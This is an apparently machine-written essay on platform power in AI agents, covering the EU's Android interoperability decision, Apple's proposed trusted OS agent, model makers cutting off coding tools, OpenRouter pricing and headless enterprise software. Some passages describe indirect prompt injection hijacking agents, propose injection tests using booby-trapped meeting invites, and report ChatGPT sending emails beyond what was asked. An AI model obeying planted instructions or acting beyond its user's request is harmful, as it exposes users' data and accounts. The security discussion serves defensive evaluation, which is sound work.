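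Compliance will also be hard for outsiders to check. The draft often required Google to open particular *application programming interfaces* (APIs), the documented means by which one program calls another. Any developer can test whether an API works as promised. The final text more often requires equivalent functions and lets Google choose the method, so the Commission may have to compare how Gemini and its rivals behave. The Commission will also publish fewer of Google's progress reports by default.

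The rules offer some protection against a biased gatekeeper. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, points out that Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions, so if Google set an absurdly high standard, Gemini would have to pass it too. But Google could still choose tests that suit Gemini's design, or that a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

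### Google's security objection

In August, two of Google's Android security managers set out the company's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They warn that agents are vulnerable to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. An agent with access to only one app can do limited damage, but one that can read every message and operate a banking app could do far more.

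They make three complaints about the decision. Google can't require certification for ambient data, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Users can waive certification for a particular service on their own phones, and a scammer could talk them into it. Independent certifiers could admit an agent that Google or a phone maker would have rejected.

The complaint about waivers is the most convincing, because many frauds already depend on persuading a victim to change a setting or install something. But without the waiver, even people who understood the risk could not use the restricted features of an assistant that had failed certification. Google could make the waiver slow and hard to grant during a phone call, but this would also deter people with honest reasons to use it. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the planned safeguards can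 withstand this kind of abuse.

Kleidermacher and Liderman describe the access to ambient data as "hidden". But the Commission requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google, so an app shouldn't be able to record secretly if Google's own apps can't. The weakness is consent itself, because a user can understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation without knowing whether its developer stores the recording safely. The Commission declined Google's request to restrict this feature but left Google room to ask again.

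Google complains that it would have no oversight of apps that go through an outside certifier. That is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the decision, which says Google approves those certifiers and may revoke any certificate. Google may simply want the final say on each application, which is the power that most worries its competitors.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also cite large figures for fraud, including $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in one year. These figures show that scams are a serious problem, but not how many more there would be if rival assistants had Gemini's access. Twelve outside specialists signed the post in support of closer consultation with security experts. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well, but their employers might gain business from stricter certification.

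Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, replied to the objection before the final decision. Colville works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. He accepts that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities, but points out that people have installed software with deep access to their desktop computers for decades without a general collapse in security, and that Apple lets outside AI systems run on its Macs. He adds that spyware has got into Google's and Apple's own app stores, and that researchers have found vulnerabilities in Gemini.

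This reply shows that closed systems can fail too, but it doesn't settle how dangerous open ones will be, because agents behave less predictably than older desktop software. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account after being told only to "continue". She proposes giving every assistant, including Google's, the same practical tests. For example, an assistant asked to rearrange a meeting might receive an invitation containing malicious instructions, or lose permission to read the calendar halfway through. Publishing most of the results would give users evidence that neither Google nor its rivals could dismiss as marketing.

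Google has appealed to the EU's General Court (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, 29 September 2026). Oliver Bethell, the company's senior director for competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also maintains that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, and Google's draft certification terms are still due in February.

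*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also objects to the law's reach, arguing that the Commission is intervening in markets for AI services that are "wholly distinct" from Android. The services are separate products from Android, but someone who buys an Android phone gets an operating system that favours one of them. The decision addresses that link. It doesn't require Google to share the large Gemini models that run in its data centres. The built-in models it covers already come with Android, and other developers can already use them.

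### Apple's alternative

Apple told the Commission in May that the draft measures were dangerous, even though they applied only to its biggest competitor. It plainly expects similar demands for the iPhone. In its submission, Apple (2026) complained that the draft relied almost entirely on users' consent. The certification scheme in the final decision addresses part of that complaint, but not for the microphone, camera and screen. Apple also objected that rivals would benefit, without contributing, from years of the kind of investment it makes itself.

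Its most interesting idea is a "trusted OS agent", which belongs to the operating system and stands between outside assistants and the phone. If someone asked ChatGPT to send a hotel confirmation to their partner, ChatGPT would pass the request to the phone's agent rather than search the mailbox itself. The phone's agent would check that the request matched what the user wanted, find the email and send it.

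This would improve security, because ChatGPT would never see the rest of the mailbox and an attacker who hijacked ChatGPT would still have to get past the phone's agent. But the phone's agent would then orchestrate everything that happened on the device, and ChatGPT would depend on it for each step. Apple could see which tasks people gave to rival assistants, and a slow or clumsy phone agent would make all of those assistants look worse. Apple says the outside assistants would be as easy to open as its own and could compete on the quality of their AI. The competition would be fairer if Siri had to send its requests through the same agent and got the same answers.

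### Siri's outside models

Apple already uses other companies' AI in Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for this. Users talk to Siri rather than Gemini, so Apple keeps the relationship with them.

Google, in turn, pays Apple for access to users. Evidence in the US government's search case against Google showed that it paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. That is twenty times the reported price of the Gemini deal. The two payments buy different things, and a search default brings in advertising revenue, but the gap suggests that a leading model is much easier to replace than access to iPhone users. The court in that case has since barred Google from making exclusive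 deals to distribute Gemini, although Google may still pay for placement.

Unlike Gemini, ChatGPT is visible to Apple's users, who can choose it by name. The new Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri but lets people switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). The switch may give ChatGPT some of the exposure that OpenAI reportedly found lacking, but people who never use the switch will stay with Siri.

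Apple may be preparing to admit more assistants. Many had expected it to announce support for other chatbots at its developer conference in June, but it didn't, according to *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026). In September, a programmer found signs of such support in the code of iOS 27. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that a mechanism called Model Delegation lets Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) says the code would let users replace Siri AI altogether.

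As an extension of Siri, Claude would be a component service, since Siri would receive each request first and could decide whether to pass it on. If Claude replaced Siri, it would receive requests directly and choose which services to call. The code is in private frameworks, which Apple reserves for its own use, so Apple can abandon the feature or limit it to chosen partners.

### Apple's share of AI subscriptions

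Apple also earns money from assistants that are not integrated into Siri. As of February 2026, it charged a 15% to 30% commission on in-app purchases in the United States, according to Truth on the Market's *The Blind Spots of Brightline Rules* (2026). When a large developer sells a $20 monthly subscription through its iPhone app, it typically pays Apple $6 a month for the first year and $3 a month after that.

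Apple's commission takes a larger share of the margin from an AI company than from most software firms, because the AI company has to pay more for computation. For example, if a $20 monthly subscription costs $12 to serve, the company keeps $8 when the customer pays on its website (ignoring card fees) but only $2 when the customer pays through Apple at the full 30% rate. The commission takes 75% of the margin. Apple doesn't have to pay this commission on its own assistant, Siri.

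Apple doesn't publish what it earns from AI subscriptions. At the 30% rate, a million people paying $20 a month would bring it $72 million a year, and about 14 million would cover the reported $1 billion cost of Gemini. Many of ChatGPT's nearly 100 million paying users have cheaper plans or pay on the web, so Apple could earn far less from them than if they all paid $20 a month through its App Store.

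Courts and regulators have made it harder for Apple to insist on its commission. In April 2025, in a lawsuit brought by the game developer Epic Games, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had defied an earlier order to let apps direct customers to other ways to pay. She barred Apple from charging anything on purchases made through links to outside payment options in the United States. That December, an appeals court upheld the finding but ruled that Apple could charge something, and left the lower court to decide how much. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for similar restrictions. Apple appealed, and changed its EU terms to let apps promote offers outside the App Store while still charging fees on the resulting sales.

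AI companies can use these rulings more easily than many other developers. A subscriber can pay for ChatGPT on a computer and then log in on an iPhone, which earns Apple nothing. People who first find an assistant in the App Store are more likely to pay in the app, so Apple earns most from new customers on phones.

### Whether agents make the phone matter less

If Thompson is right that agents will push apps into the background, app stores should lose some influence. A cloud agent such as Meta's Muse or one of OpenAI's dots has its own browser, so it can book a hotel without an app on the user's phone. The user then needs the phone mainly to send requests and approve payments, which almost any phone can do.

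This would affect Apple's influence more than its income. Apple takes no commission on hotel rooms, taxi rides or groceries, the purchases that people are most likely to delegate to an agent. It does charge commission on digital goods such as games, which few people will ask an agent to play for them. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers found that games brought in about 70% of the App Store's revenue.

Websites can block cloud agents, as Amazon does, which could make the phone more important again. An agent that operates the customer's own app on the customer's phone is harder to tell apart from the customer. It may also have a stronger legal position in the United States under the Perplexity ruling, because the customer's own device contacts the shop. As more websites block cloud agents, agent makers will increasingly want screen automation and similar features, which Google and Apple control.

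The owner of the operating system therefore has power over an agent when a task needs the phone's own apps, data and sensors. It has much less power over tasks that an agent can complete on the web. From August 2027, the Android decision should reduce Google's power over tasks that depend on the phone in Europe, if the decision is upheld on appeal and certification works. Nothing comparable yet applies to Siri's rivals on the iPhone.

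Apple's position also depends on whether people choose a phone for its assistant. Colville reports that in June 2026 Apple said it would not release its new Siri AI in Europe, and blamed the Commission. He suspects a pressure tactic, since Apple had earlier withheld live translation for AirPods there before releasing it. Apple evidently thought it could sell iPhones without its best assistant, at least for a while. If Europeans started switching to Android phones with better agents, Apple would have a commercial reason to admit Claude and ChatGPT on good terms, whatever the Commission required.

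## Coding tools that compete with the makers of their models

Coding tools depend on AI developers for the model that writes the code, and several of those developers now sell coding tools themselves. This dependence is more basic than that of personal agents, which need access to phones controlled by Google and Apple. In the market for coding tools, the model supplier may have more power than the firm that combines the services.

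### One editor, several models

The start-up Anysphere made the code editor Cursor by copying VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, and rebuilding it around AI. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) attributes Cursor's popularity to its interface and its neutrality among models. A programmer could use Anthropic's model for one job and OpenAI's for the next without leaving the editor. Windsurf, a competing tool, also combined models from several firms.

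These coding tools are orchestrators. When a programmer asks for a change, the tool finds the relevant files, sends them to a model with the request, and applies the edits that come back. The programmer pays a subscription to the tool's maker, which pays the model's developer for each *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Because the tool's maker has the customer and can switch models, aggregation theory would predict that it has a stronger position than the model's developer.

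The model developers then began offering coding tools directly to programmers. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, that spring. Both companies were now supplying models to tools that competed with their own.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 since its release, while Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot seemed to have had it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar (2025). OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion at the time, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason for the cut. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes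 him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power.

Windsurf lost its direct supply of Claude from Anthropic over OpenAI's planned purchase of the company. It removed direct access to Claude for free users, let people connect with their own paid Anthropic keys, and recommended Google's Gemini. Windsurf restored direct access for paying users some weeks later, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company.

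Kaplan's reason is understandable, since few companies would want to supply a direct competitor. But it means the company behind a tool that relies on Claude can't freely choose its buyer.

Anthropic can also decide which of a tool's customers may use Claude. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products. Cursor kept its own access but could no longer offer Claude to xAI.

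### Subscriptions and outside harnesses

Another dispute concerned the subscriptions that programmers buy from Anthropic, which cost up to $200 a month and cover Claude Code up to certain limits. OpenCode, an open-source harness, let subscribers use Claude without Claude Code by sending requests that looked like Claude Code's.

Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said outside harnesses caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Many programmers suspected the real reason was cost, because an agent in OpenCode could work all night at a flat price. VentureBeat quotes both sides, including David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, who called the block "very customer hostile".

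The rules changed several times over the next few months. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* dates Anthropic's written ban to February, the month Google blocked subscribers who used Gemini through OpenClaw, another open-source agent. *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw* reproduces an April email in which Anthropic told subscribers they could use such tools only if they paid separately for the usage. OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out the open-source one. Anthropic didn't respond directly to the accusation and described the change as an engineering limit, according to Tech Defused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*.

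In May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, but paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps still draw on a subscription's ordinary limits. However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products or routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and allows Anthropic to enforce this without notice. An individual programmer may benefit from the pause, but a company would take a big risk by building a product on it.

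OpenAI used the dispute to attract customers. It let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode and other outside harnesses, and in May it offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) predicts that every model maker will eventually drop unlimited plans, because an agent can make thousands of requests a day while a person makes dozens or hundreds. Until then, outside harnesses can benefit from competition between model makers, but only while at least one of them is willing to subsidize heavy use to win customers.

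### What a $200 plan costs to supply

One Claude Code user estimated that a month of work on the $200 plan could easily have cost more than $1,000 at Anthropic's list prices. By that estimate, an independent tool that charged the same user $200 and paid list price for Claude would lose more than $800 that month.

Anthropic pays only its own cost of running the model. If that cost is a share c of the list price, serving this customer costs Anthropic $1,000 × c, and it breaks even when c is 20%. Anthropic doesn't publish c, so the table shows two possible values. The table also includes a hypothetical light user, whose work would cost $100 at list prices.

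| Customer on a $200 plan | Independent tool | Model maker, c = 20% | Model maker, c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user ($100 at list price) | $100 | $180 | $160 |
| Heavy user ($1,000 at list price) | −$800 | $0 | −$200 |
| Average of nine light users and one heavy user | $10 | $162 | $124 |

With nine light users for every heavy one, the tool barely makes money and the model maker makes a lot. If the share of heavy users doubled to two in ten, the tool would lose $80 per customer, while the model maker would still earn $144 or $88. The tool could cap usage, but that would give heavy users a reason to move to the model maker's own product.

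Competition lawyers call this a *margin squeeze* when the gap between a dominant supplier's wholesale and retail prices is too small for an efficient competitor to survive. Some people in the industry think it is deliberate. benn's *Your agent will be your undoing* presents the argument that Anthropic built Claude Code and "priced it to win", and that a lab that wants a market makes it unprofitable for everyone else.

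Anthropic planned, then paused, credits that would have made the gap explicit. A $200 subscriber would have received $200 of usage in outside harnesses at full list price, according to Codersera's *Anthropic's June 15 Billing Change* (2026). If the user's estimate is typical of heavy use, the same subscription could buy at least five times as much work inside Claude Code.

The model maker's advantage shrinks when it runs short of chips, because serving the heavy user then means giving up close to the $1,000 that businesses would pay for the same tokens. Anthropic has struggled to get enough computing power, so cost is a plausible reason for its restrictions, even if its complaints about bugs are also true.

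### Cursor gets a model and an owner

A coding tool can avoid depending on a competitor's model by running its own. Cursor launched its own model, Composer, in late 2025. eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* reports that Cursor has since announced Composer 3, which it trained from scratch without Kimi, an open Chinese model. The mention of Kimi suggests that Cursor had relied on it before.

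Training a large model takes far more chips than a start-up normally has. By June 2026 Cursor had annualised revenue of nearly $2.6 billion, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), and was training Composer with SpaceX on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. That month SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) explains that Cursor gained access to SpaceX's chips, while xAI, which had lost dozens of engineers and data staff, gained talent and a better chance in AI-assisted coding. In July the two released Grok 4.5, a model they had built together.

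SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the end date, and refused to provide any new models before then, including its forthcoming Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership.

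OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since Cursor competes with Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they buy their own keys, but they then pay OpenAI directly and Cursor loses that revenue. European law offers little help, because the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

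Michael Truell, a founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. According to the news digest Simplify, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI answered that tokens don't measure revenue or value. A tool with several suppliers can lose one and keep working, as Cursor presumably could. But programmers may save the most expensive model for their hardest problems, so 5% of the tokens could represent much more than 5% of what they pay for.

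### How easily developers switch models

If models are interchangeable, a firm that sends each request to the best or cheapest one should gain power over the companies that make them. OpenRouter, the best-known test of this idea, gives developers one account and one technical format for models from many companies, so they can often switch models by changing a single line of code.

Developers switch models quickly. In late November 2026, after Google launched a new Gemini 4 model, Google's share of combined spending on Google and Anthropic models rose by more than 10 percentage points in one week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from developers trying out the new model. The venture investor Tunguz (2025) reported that most models on OpenRouter lost 60% to 70% of their users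 within a month, although Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%.

Cheap Chinese models have gained the most. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* reports that Chinese labs account for more than half of OpenRouter usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025. Six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens developers used on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In December a DeepSeek model was still first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with six times the tokens of the next model, even after its usage fell 28%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth.

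Closed models receive a much larger share of spending than of tokens. Open models handled about 69% of tokens in a 2026 snapshot by Tunguz, who had described them a year earlier as 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones. If open models cost a tenth as much on average, closed models would receive about 82% of spending for their 31% of tokens. At a hundredth of the price, closed models would receive 98%. Developers seem to treat models as interchangeable for routine work but still pay far more for the best ones.

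The average price per token fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, while the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026) found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026. If that remained true, the average probably fell mainly because developers moved to cheaper models.

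By autumn, lower prices were bringing in little extra money. EconoTimes reports that a measure of price elasticity, which compares the growth in use with the fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. A value above 1 means spending rises as prices fall. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% while spending hardly changed.

None of this has made OpenRouter especially powerful. It keeps about 5% of what developers spend on models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates its annualised revenue in July at $140 million, which implies about $2.8 billion in spending on models. Its revenue is growing fast, but the shift to cheap models had cut its revenue per token by about 60% since March. Developers can replace OpenRouter as easily as it lets them replace a model, either by going directly to DeepSeek or by using a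 competing router such as Vercel's. They also get most of the savings from switching models.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, since they chose a service designed to make switching easy. A company that has connected an agent to its code, permissions and internal tools may be much slower to change.

Cheap models could still solve the coding tool's problem in the $200 example. If an open model did the heavy user's work at a tenth of Claude's list price, the tool would pay $100 instead of $1,000 and keep $100 of the $200. Programmers would have to accept that model, at least for most tasks.

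### Model and harness built together

Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) that models are becoming harder to replace. In a coding agent, the harness prompts the model to write code, runs the code, returns any errors and prompts the model to try again. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model drew little attention when it was released in November 2025. In December, Claude Code began to complete tasks that took hours, and Thompson credits changes to the harness as well as the model.

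Thompson combines this with Christensen's principle that profit goes to whoever integrates the parts that matter. If a good agent needs a model and harness designed to work together, Anthropic and OpenAI should earn more than people expected, and tools that treat models as interchangeable should struggle. In March 2026 he thought Google had a strong model but not yet a compelling harness. He was answering the analyst Horace Dediu, who had praised Apple for licensing Gemini cheaply because it could change suppliers whenever a better model appeared.

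Developing a model and its harness together has a plausible technical advantage. A model maker can train its model inside its own harness, on the same tools and file-editing commands the model will use later. A harness that supports models from ten companies has to handle the different ways they were trained to use tools. A paper from Meta, which benn quotes, describes training the harness and model together as the natural next step for research, so the advantage may grow.

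OpenCode weakens Thompson's case. Its users already had Claude Code and went to some trouble to run the same model in a different harness. VentureBeat reports that many heavy users found Claude Code limiting, and attributes much of its sudden popularity to the Ralph Wiggum plugin, which kept sending errors back to Claude until the code passed its tests. Users promoted that method, which suggests that outsiders can also improve a harness. But flat-rate pricing also attracted people to OpenCode, so OpenCode's popularity doesn't prove that they preferred its harness.

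Cursor's sale fits Thompson's prediction, since one owner now has the models, chips and editor. The sale doesn't show that integrated agents work better, because Cursor had another reason to integrate. Model makers could undercut it or cut off its access to their models. The market could end up with a few integrated firms even if separate models and harnesses worked equally well, because the firms with the best models refused to supply independent tools on good terms.

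### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft is a harder test of Thompson's argument, because it has far more customers than Cursor and had planned to treat models as interchangeable. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work based on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which is Claude Code with a graphical interface. Microsoft's version runs in the cloud and uses a company's own documents and access rules. Microsoft included it in E7, a new package priced at $99 per employee per month, about twice the price of its previous top package. Copilot Cowork went live in mid-June, according to Ambient Advantage's *SpaceX's $60B Cursor Acquisition, Copilot Cowork Goes Live* (2026).

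Thompson treats this as an admission. Microsoft's older Copilot chatbot could use models from different makers, but to offer an agent good enough to justify $99, Microsoft took the model and harness together from Anthropic and will have to share more of its profit. Stratechery's *Commoditizing Suppliers* summarises his view that Microsoft wants to make its suppliers interchangeable but now faces one with "a point of integration of their own".

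That is good evidence that Microsoft couldn't quickly build something as attractive from interchangeable parts, but weaker evidence about which company has more bargaining power. Microsoft still sets the price, bills customers, and holds the documents and permissions that the agent would be much less useful without. Employees see a Microsoft product, much as iPhone users see Siri rather than Gemini. The two companies haven't published how they divide the revenue.

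The new package brings in roughly $50 more per employee each month. If Microsoft paid list price and an employee's agent used $30 of Claude, Microsoft would keep $20 before its other costs. If the agent used $200, Microsoft would lose $150, the same problem Cursor had. Microsoft can probably negotiate a better price than a start-up could, and most office workers may use agents lightly, but Cowork could become more expensive to supply if it succeeds and people use it more.

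Microsoft's bargaining power therefore depends on whether it could replace Claude in Cowork and still charge $99. It had reason to prepare for that from the start, because in the week Cowork went live, the US government had just forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its best model.

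## Specialist business software behind a general agent

An office agent such as Copilot Cowork needs a company's records, and companies keep many of these, such as ledgers, patient files, contracts and customer accounts, in specialist software. The makers of that software used to sell complete products for each job, but general agents can now do much of the same work by combining separate tools.

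Some founders and investors therefore advise specialist firms to *go headless*: to give up their own screens and become a component service that general agents call. Hydari and Muzaffar explain that an agent can bring a specialist far more users than it could reach alone, and that engineers who no longer build screens can improve the product itself. But users then deal with the agent and may never learn whose tool did the work.

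Salesforce, whose software holds companies' records of their customers, took a version of this advice in April 2026. Its co-founder Parker Harris had asked, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" The company then launched Headless 360, which it says lets agents use everything on its platform without opening a browser. But Salesforce also sells software for managing agents, in competition with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so it isn't settling for being a component.

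### Platforms that manage a company's agents

OpenAI launched its own agent platform, Frontier, in February 2026. Frontier's agents can operate other business software, including Salesforce and the personnel system Workday. In *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, Goldman (2026) asked whether Frontier might eventually replace such software.

OpenAI (2026) says Frontier connects a company's databases, customer records and internal applications so all of its agents work from the same information. The agents can open files, run code and call tools, while managers assess the results. Each agent has its own permissions and an identity much like an employee's login. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents* adds that companies can limit an agent's access to what a task requires and trace its actions in detailed logs. The agents may come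 from OpenAI, the customer or another vendor. *Management for Agents* reports that administrators can import them, decide who may use them and manage billing.

Microsoft's Agent 365 keeps a register of a company's agents and manages their identities through Entra, which many companies already use for employees' logins. Google's Gemini Enterprise lets employees use agents from Google and other firms in one place, and lets administrators control them centrally. Salesforce's Agent Fabric also governs agents from several vendors, and its marketplace lists more than 1,000 agents, tools and MCP servers.

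On all of these platforms, as with MCP, the customer's administrator chooses the suppliers, so the platform's maker benefits mainly from how hard it is to leave. A company moving 500 agents off Frontier would have to set up their permissions again and might lose the memories the agents had built up. OpenAI also sends engineers to work alongside customers and passes what they learn to its researchers, so it can see which jobs specialist software still does better.

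Several specialists have joined Frontier anyway. Its first partners include Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Abridge and Ambience, which turn doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes. They gain access to OpenAI's large customers but risk teaching OpenAI what those customers need.

### Invoices and audit opinions

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that whether a specialist can safely go headless depends on two variables. *Verification cost* is the cost of confirming that an output is correct, complete and fit to act on. *Responsibility transferability* is how far the duty to answer for that output can pass to someone else, for instance through a warranty or insurance.

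Suppose an agent uses a specialist tool to extract the totals from 10,000 invoices. A clerk can check 200 randomly chosen totals against the originals in an afternoon. If all 200 are right, the company can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 1.5% (a common shortcut divides 3 by the sample size). The tool's maker can also guarantee a level of accuracy and pay for mistakes. Because the company can check the work quickly and hold the maker responsible for errors, there are few obstacles to selling this tool as a component.

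An audit opinion on the same company's accounts is different, because there is no original to compare it with. If the auditor treats total errors below $1 million as immaterial, one $50,000 invoice booked in the wrong year doesn't matter, but twenty such invoices reach the threshold. The auditor has to judge whether the first one is an accident or part of a pattern, document the evidence and have a colleague review it. The audit firm then signs the opinion and remains responsible for it. Even if an agent reached the right conclusion, nobody could rely on it without the evidence and the signature.

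Hydari and Muzaffar call such evidence trails, review procedures and signing rights *accountability assets*, because they let someone defend an output afterwards. The idea extends work by the economist David Teece, who showed that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. EMI developed the CT scanner, but GE and Siemens had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks to build a business on it. Hydari and Muzaffar expect that when general models can imitate a specialist's drafting or analysis, the profit will similarly go to the owner of the accountability assets.

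They describe three positions a specialist firm can take. A *component* maker lets agents call its tool and competes on accuracy, reliability and price. An *integrated platform* lets agents start work and request results, but keeps the evidence, review and signature in its own system. A *dual-track* firm sells some tasks as components and keeps control of the final commitment.

| Task | Is the output cheap to check? | Can responsibility move? | Position |
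|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures from invoices | Yes | Yes | Component |
| Find legal precedents | Yes, by looking up the cases | Yes, for the search results | Component |
| Give an audit opinion | No | No | Integrated platform |
| Support a doctor's treatment decision | No | No | Integrated platform |
| Draft a legal brief, then file it | More easily for the draft than for the filing | Not for the filing | Dual-track |
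| Score suppliers, then approve one | More easily for the score than for the approval | Not for the approval | Dual-track |

Going headless can also create work for customers. Suppose an insurer requires a manager to approve every claim above $5,000. Its claims software stores that rule in one place, but staff who switch to a general agent may copy it into 40 sets of instructions. If the insurer lowers the limit to $3,000 and staff forget to update three of those sets, the agents using them will keep paying $4,000 claims without a manager's approval. Hydari and Muzaffar call this burden *rule debt*. Rule debt may also strengthen the orchestrator, since a company that doesn't know where all its rules are will struggle to move them to another platform.

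### How well the theory fits

Hydari and Muzaffar chose their cases to illustrate the theory, and they acknowledge that its propositions still need empirical tests.

Salesforce's Headless 360 offers some support for the theory. Salesforce (2026) warns developers that they can't rely on the screen to enforce rules once agents bypass it. For example, if a form hides the discount field from junior staff, an agent that calls the database directly skips the form, so the developer has to attach the rule to the data instead. Salesforce is therefore giving up some control of the screen while keeping the permissions and approval rules, in line with the theory. But Salesforce is promoting its own product, and this evidence doesn't show that customers will pay more for those controls.

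A bigger difficulty is that the software maker often isn't the one accountable. An audit firm signs the opinion, a doctor answers for the treatment and a lawyer files the brief. Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge that control may stay with the customer or a professional, but this weakens the case that specialist software makers will keep the profit. If an audit firm can move its evidence and review procedures to another system, it can replace its current supplier, however important the signature is.

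The orchestrators are also building their own accountability tools. Frontier's identities, permissions and logs cover part of what an auditor or regulator would want to see. A log of an agent's actions could make the specialist's own records less necessary, although it doesn't prove that the agent's conclusion was sound.

### Slack and SAP set terms for agents

Salesforce, which owns Slack, limited outside AI tools' access to Slack without shutting them out completely. In May 2025, it changed the terms for software that connects to Slack. The new terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes of messages, and the use of the data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Many customers had relied on outside applications that kept such copies.

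One of those applications was Glean, an AI tool that searches all of a company's software. Glean indexes documents and messages in advance so it can quickly rank a Slack message against an email or a contract. Without a lasting index of Slack, it has to query Slack for each new question and use only the results Slack returns. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) quotes Glean telling customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data". Salesforce said it wanted to handle customer data thoughtfully and transparently. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, considered the change arguably a major blow to Glean's product.

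That October, Salesforce announced a replacement consisting of a real-time search interface and an MCP server for outside agents (*Slack Expands Platform to Power Secure, Context-Aware AI Apps and Agents*, 2025). Slack (2025) described the accompanying changes to its terms as minor, so the limits on copying presumably remained. Slack's own search engine selects the messages that outside agents receive. Salesforce also promotes its own assistant, Slackbot, as "the front door to the Agentic Enterprise", so Glean depends on a competitor's search engine to search Slack.

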